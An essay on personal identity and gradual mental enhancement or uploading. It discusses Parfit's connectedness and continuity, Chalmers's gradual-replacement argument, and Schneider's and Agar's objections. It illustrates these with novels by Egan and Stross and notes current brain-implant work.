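In *Diaspora*, Orlando makes a chain of copies of himself to talk to an alien. Each copy differs only slightly from its neighbor, but the last may have very little in common with him. They can't all be Orlando, because they exist at the same time and could disagree with one another. If he had instead made the same changes to himself, one after another, until he could understand the alien directly, the resulting mind would be the same as the last copy's. But there would only ever have been one of him, and most people would find it much easier to say he had survived.

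Anyone who alters their mind to keep up with greater ones has to ask whether the mind that catches up will be theirs. They may also ask whether it will care about the things they care about, which is a separate question because a person can survive a change in values. A man who joins a monastery at fifty and gives up everything he used to enjoy is still the same man, even if his friends hardly recognize him. Values can also outlive the person who held them, as when a woman dies and leaves a daughter who believes in her cause as strongly as she did.

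### Links and chains

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) distinguished two ways a person's present mind can relate to a later one. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having the same character. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. A woman of eighty may remember her wedding but have forgotten her first day at school. If she still remembered her first school day when she married, a chain of memory joins her to the schoolgirl, although no direct memory does.

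Connectedness, unlike continuity, comes in degrees. Parfit compared connectedness to being closely related to someone and continuity to simply being related, since all our relatives are equally our relatives. Connectedness also fades along a chain, as the eighty-year-old's memory shows. Identity can't fade this way, because if the schoolgirl is the bride and the bride is the old woman, then the schoolgirl is the old woman. A psychological theory of identity therefore has to use continuity.

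The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that people ordinarily assume they have a special reason to care about one future person because that person will be them. Parfit came to think that identity matters less than people assume, and that they should care about the psychological links between their present and future selves. According to *PHI 350 Parfit*, a University of Kentucky course handout, he also made the stronger claim that connectedness (direct links) may matter more than continuity (overlapping chains of those links). If he is right, someone could survive for ten thousand years and still have little reason to look forward to most of them.

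### A hundred steps

Imagine that a woman named Ana has a mind made of 100 equal parts, which include her memories, skills, beliefs and aims. Once a year, she replaces one of the original parts with something that helps her follow greater minds. After *n* years,

original contents left = (100 − *n*) percent

Each year she keeps 99 percent of the mind she had the year before. Nobody would say she had died because she traded her school French for a better grasp of geometry. After fifty years, half of the original mind is left. After a hundred, none is left, and the last mind shares nothing with the first unless some of the new parts happen to resemble the old ones.

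Ana is still continuous with that mind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit counted two minds as strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct links as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. If we simplify this to sharing half their contents, Ana at the start is strongly connected to Ana in year fifty, who is strongly connected to Ana in year one hundred, so two strong connections are enough to join minds that have nothing in common.

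If she chose a part at random each year, she would sometimes replace a replacement, which would slow the process, but almost all of the original would still eventually be replaced. On average, about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰) would remain after a century, and less than 1 percent after about 460 years.

It is hard to say when Ana dies, if she does. Choosing any one year seems arbitrary, because that year's change was no bigger than the others. She might instead die gradually, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* notes a widespread intuition that nobody can be a bit dead. In the 2009 *Aurealis* interview, Egan recalled a documentary about a man who, at 37, lost all memory of his life. The filmmakers asked the philosopher Mary Warnock whether he was still the same person, and she replied that there was no right answer. Egan agreed, saying "We just don't have the words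 to describe the situation."

At the end of *Diaspora*, his character Yatima looks for an answer anyway, searching for whatever has stayed the same in ver since ve was an orphan. Even one such thing would link ver directly to the beginning. But it might be part of the basic architecture that every Konishi citizen shares, in which case it would do little to distinguish Yatima from the others.

### Dave's brain

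David Chalmers, one of the philosophers who devised the example of Otto's notebook, is fairly optimistic about gradual change. He sees four possible outcomes for people in a world of greater minds: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. In *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper, he writes that matching the speed and capacity of nonbiological minds will probably mean giving up the biological brain altogether.

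He imagines a man named Dave who has 1 percent of his brain replaced each month by a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. After 100 months, Dave has no brain tissue left. Chalmers argues:

1. Dave after each month is the same person as Dave the month before.
2. If that is true of every month, Dave after 100 months is the same person as Dave at the start.
3. So Dave survives.

If someone rejects the first step, the replacements can be made smaller, down to one neuron at a time. That person would then have to say that losing a single neuron can kill someone, yet people lose neurons all the time. Chalmers also thinks Dave stays conscious throughout. Otherwise his experience would have to vanish with one tiny replacement, or fade while he kept insisting that nothing had changed.

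Dave's numbers match Ana's, but he loses much less. His new circuits keep every memory and habit, so at the end he is as connected to his earlier self as he would have been had he kept his brain. Chalmers's argument supports changing what a mind runs on, but people who want to keep pace also have to change what is in it. He thinks they too could reasonably be said to survive, even with a completely new mental design, if each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. Ana meets that condition every year, so he would probably say that she survives, though she might still wonder whether keeping pace is worth it.

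Chalmers also gives an argument for the other side. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts a digital copy, DigiDave. The original, BioDave, goes home to his family, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and DigiDave isn't. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

Chalmers is unsure how to settle this. He would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain all at once, but is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a traveler and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. About 38 percent leaned toward calling this survival and 31 percent toward calling it death.

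### Two Ambers

Stross's Amber is in DigiDave's position when she leaves for the stars as software while another Amber stays at home. One reply to the argument about DigiDave is that a person survives as whoever is most closely related to them afterwards. On that view, the Amber at home is Amber at first, because she keeps the body. Years later, she takes on a commune's personality to escape her debts. The Amber on the starship may then be the closest match, in which case she has become Amber because of something that happened light-years away. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on events elsewhere.

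He thinks optimists should treat such cases as fission. On this view, which comes from Parfit, one person divides into two and survives in both, though neither is identical to the original. The fission view fits the Macxes better. Both Ambers remember growing up with Pamela, but only one remembers marrying Sadeq. When Sirhan sues the returning Amber for child support, he is asking her to pay for a decision she neither remembers nor intended. If responsibility depends on memory and intention, his case is weak.

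Fission is less comforting in the case of the Pierre who stayed behind and killed himself. His copy was alive on the starship, with all his memories up to the day it left. But the copy hadn't lived through the years that made the other Pierre want to die, and the memories of those years were lost when he died.

The dead people whom the Vile Offspring reconstruct and send to Saturn have even weaker links to their originals. Chalmers discusses rebuilding a mind from records, and says an optimist would see it as waking someone from a long coma, while a pessimist would see a copy at best. He plans to keep writing about the subject, in case his successors reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong," and they will have his books, lectures and video to work from. For someone who died in 1890 and left a few letters, the Vile Offspring would have to invent most of the mind, and the result wouldn't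 be connected to anyone who had lived.

### "Learning to Be Me"

In Greg Egan's "Learning to Be Me", which Wikipedia's *Learning to Be Me* dates to July 1990, the original mind and its copy share one head. Everyone has a small computer in their head called the Ndoli Device, or the jewel, which receives everything the brain receives and tries to produce the same thoughts. Personal Anthology's *‘Learning to Be Me’ by Greg Egan* (2025) explains that the jewel learns by being reset whenever its thoughts differ from the brain's. A component called the teacher makes these corrections.

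Most people eventually switch. Surgeons remove the brain, and the jewel takes over the body. Russell (2022) points out in *Learning to Be Me by Greg Egan* that switching amounts to immortality, because a jewel never deteriorates and people can replace other body parts as they wear out.

The narrator is six when his parents tell him about the jewel. When they later switch, he hates them for it. As he grows up, he can't decide whether a jewel is conscious, or which of the two he is. Asking himself doesn't help, because the brain and the jewel would give the same answer. He puts off the operation longer than most people, then agrees to it.

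Shortly before the operation, he loses control of his body. It goes on walking and talking without him, and he realizes that he is the jewel. The teacher has broken down, so nothing now forces his thoughts to match the brain's. The brain has been controlling the body all along and hasn't noticed anything wrong. The narrator can't warn anybody, and he is terrified that someone will discover the fault and erase him by correcting it. Nobody discovers it, surgeons destroy the brain as planned, and the jewel takes control of the man's body and continues his marriage.

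A reader can't tell which mind is speaking until the teacher fails. The two minds are about as connected as minds can be. On Parfit's view, the man with the brain loses only the few days of thoughts that the jewel doesn't share, like a patient who can't remember the week before an accident. But the man was conscious, wanted to live and expected to wake up, so his loss may be greater than that comparison suggests.

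A normal switch is no better for the brain. The only difference is that the jewel never finds out there were two of them. Chalmers expects most people to accept gradual uploading once they see friends go through it and behave as they always have. People who have switched in Egan's story also do, but the teacher has trained their jewels for years to produce that behavior, so it proves very little. The narrator of "Closer", a later Egan story about the same device, switches at eighteen "with no qualms whatsoever", although many of his friends have some.

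### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the jewel to argue against merging with AI. In a *Financial Times* article quoted in *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be Suicide*, she assumes that the jewel works perfectly and still doubts that it could ever be the person. In *The Future of the Mind*, she describes someone who adds a memory chip, then years later an internet-connected chip, and so on, and asks when that person will no longer be there.

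Many enthusiasts for uploading believe that a person is a pattern and survives wherever the pattern does. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract from Schneider's 2019 book, tests this against Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but he is still lying in the scanner with the tumor while the android goes off to live his life. Both have his pattern, but there was only one Jake, so having the pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

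Schneider considers adding the condition that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time. Jake walks out of the laboratory and the android starts up somewhere else, so Jake is the man with the tumor. That answer is sensible, but the condition also means that nobody can survive by being scanned. It doesn't rule out Dave's survival, because his circuits go in one by one while he carries on with his life. To reject that too, someone would have to hold that a person is their brain tissue. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, list this among the main theories of what a person is, but don't claim to know that it's true.

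Turner and Schneider imagine a shop selling a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Since philosophers can't agree on whether the customer would survive, they recommend "metaphysical humility". They want sellers to disclose the dispute, as drug companies disclose side effects, and provisionally advise people to choose biological enhancements over those that replace parts of the brain. This is good advice for a healthy customer, but less useful to someone like Orlando, who is dying when Yatima uploads him and has no safer option.

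Turner and Schneider also discuss the view that a person needs a life story, not just connected memories. The two views differ on Manfred's glasses. The glasses strengthen his links to his past by preserving memories he would otherwise lose, but if they also arrange those memories into a story, they might leave him with a biography he hasn't written. Economics 2.0 does more damage to a life story. If Sirhan is right that its participants leave behind only a log of transactions, the log could be accurate even if there were no longer a person whose story it told.

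### The poet and the mourner

Robert Gu's treatment restores many of the links to his earlier self that Alzheimer's disease had broken. As a patient, he mistook his granddaughter for his dead sister. The man who wakes up in his son's house is much more like the famous poet he once was. He has lost his gift for poetry, but he still values it above anything else in himself and wants it back so badly that he makes a deal with the Mysterious Stranger.

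Losing a link to an earlier self can be good. Gu's son Bob would be glad if some of his father's character had not returned, and a kinder Gu might eventually agree. People try to break such links when they give up drinking or get over a grudge. Counting how much of Gu has survived would not distinguish good losses from bad ones, because his cruelty would count the same as his poetry.

Inoshiro is nearly the reverse of Gu. After ve has watched most of the fleshers die, ve runs an outlook that stops ver caring about the physical world. Nothing suggests that ve forgets Liana or Atlanta, so if survival depends on memory, Inoshiro has survived almost completely. But ve went to Atlanta to save the fleshers, and ve no longer thinks it matters what happens there.

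An ordinary mourner might take a pill to get through the funeral and still love the person who died. Inoshiro's outlook removes the grief by removing the reason for it. Ve isn't unhappy and chose the outlook freely, so it is hard to say that anyone has wronged ver. But the only person who could object is the Inoshiro who existed before the change. Inoshiro's outlook put an end to vis plans, whereas the citizens on the flight to the stars use outlooks to carry out a plan they already had.

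### For and against becoming posthuman

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement, which would take people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. One of his arguments treats uploading as a bet. If John Searle is right that running a program isn't enough for a mind, anyone who destroys their brain to upload will die. By the time uploading is possible, medicine should also be able to keep people who don't upload healthy for a very long time. Uploaders would therefore risk losing a good life to get a somewhat better one.

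Whether uploading is a good bet depends on what people would be giving up. If an uploaded life would be 20 percent better than a biological one, uploading is worthwhile only when the chance of ending up as unconscious software is below about 17 percent. For somebody with an hour to live, almost any chance of success would make uploading worthwhile. Agar's argument against uploading should therefore persuade most of the fleshers before the gamma-ray burst but hardly any afterwards.

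Agar also argues that some things are valuable for humans without being valuable for every possible mind. Running a marathon means a great deal to someone who has trained for a year, but it would mean nothing to a being that could do it in two minutes, and that being might find the memory of the training just as dull. A person enhanced that far could remain continuous with their old self and no longer value anything that self had loved. Agar does not object to more modest improvements.

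Nick Bostrom takes the other side in "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008). He compares becoming posthuman to growing up, which is usually good for a child even though a small child can't appreciate most of what adults care about. He thinks a person is more likely to survive the change if it happens gradually, adds abilities without removing old ones, and preserves their memories and many of their basic desires. He thinks it also helps if they choose each step, keep their friends, and can fit the change into the story of their life.

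These conditions distinguish the characters fairly well. Amber's implants mostly add to what she can do, and she keeps her memories and her quarrels with her mother. However, she was too young to choose her first implants. Inoshiro chooses freely but loses a basic desire all at once. Ana loses her memories and desires, although she changes very slowly.

Bostrom's comparison has a weakness because children can see adults who were once children and seem glad to have grown up, while nobody can yet see a posthuman. People could ask the first posthumans whether they regret the change, but Inoshiro would say ve was perfectly happy. Others can't rely on the answer of someone who has changed their own values to decide whether to do the same.

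Russell Blackford, who conducted the *Aurealis* interview, wrote *At the Dawn of a Great Transition* (2021), a book about whether people should attempt such changes. He also co-edited the 2014 collection that included Chalmers's arguments about Dave.

### Musk and Altman

Some people who build AI propose merging with it as a practical plan. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has said that people can avoid becoming obsolete by merging biological and machine intelligence. Futurism's *You could augment your intelligence with chips* describes his aim as keeping AI from conquering humanity or leaving it behind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post that a merge was probably the best outcome available and had already begun, since people were taking direction from their phones. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which works on brain interfaces. The Nation (2026)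 objects that "the digital afterlife is not for the 99.9 percent" and that billionaires want uploading as an escape from a world they are destroying.

So far, implants have mostly restored lost abilities. Neuralink's first patient, who is paralyzed, received a device with 1,024 electrodes in January 2024 and used it to move a cursor and play chess. In a 2023 study from Stanford, a woman who could no longer speak clearly produced 62 words a minute through an implant, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. Brain emulation is much further from human use. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and built a simplified simulation from it that predicted how some of the fly's feeding circuits work. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons, and nobody has copied one into software.

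### What stays the same

Egan favors much longer lives and thinks people will eventually become software or find something better, but he is impatient with those who expect it soon. In the *Aurealis* interview, he described an email from a transhumanist who said it was criminal that not every intelligent person was working on uploading, and who blamed those who delayed it for everyone who died in the meantime. Egan called this "stupendously naive". He thought that if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the upheaval could be bloodier than an ordinary century.

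In the *Albedo One* interview where he objected to the word "transhuman", Egan said that nearly all decent people in history had wanted much the same things. They wanted to minimize violence, poverty and disease, improve their descendants' lives, learn about the world and express themselves in art. He saw a tougher body or a backup of one's mind as a way to do more of this with fewer interruptions. He said that someone who had left a country with endemic violence and high infant mortality would "just laugh" if asked whether they missed their precious human frailty.

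This is a good answer to people who think that losing the body means losing everything human. It doesn't help as much with Inoshiro, who keeps the same sort of body and gives up the aims. Egan's history covers people who could change their tools and laws but had little power to change what they wanted. His citizens can edit their wants too, so their aims will last only if they choose not to change them.

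Ana could decide the same. She might resolve at the start never to replace five of her hundred parts, perhaps her love for her brother, her curiosity, her dislike of cruelty and two others. Once all the other parts have been replaced, the last mind would share only 5 percent with the first. By Parfit's count they would hardly be connected, but Ana might think she had kept the right 5 percent. She would need some way to hold herself to the decision, because the Ana of year sixty may want to replace those five parts too.
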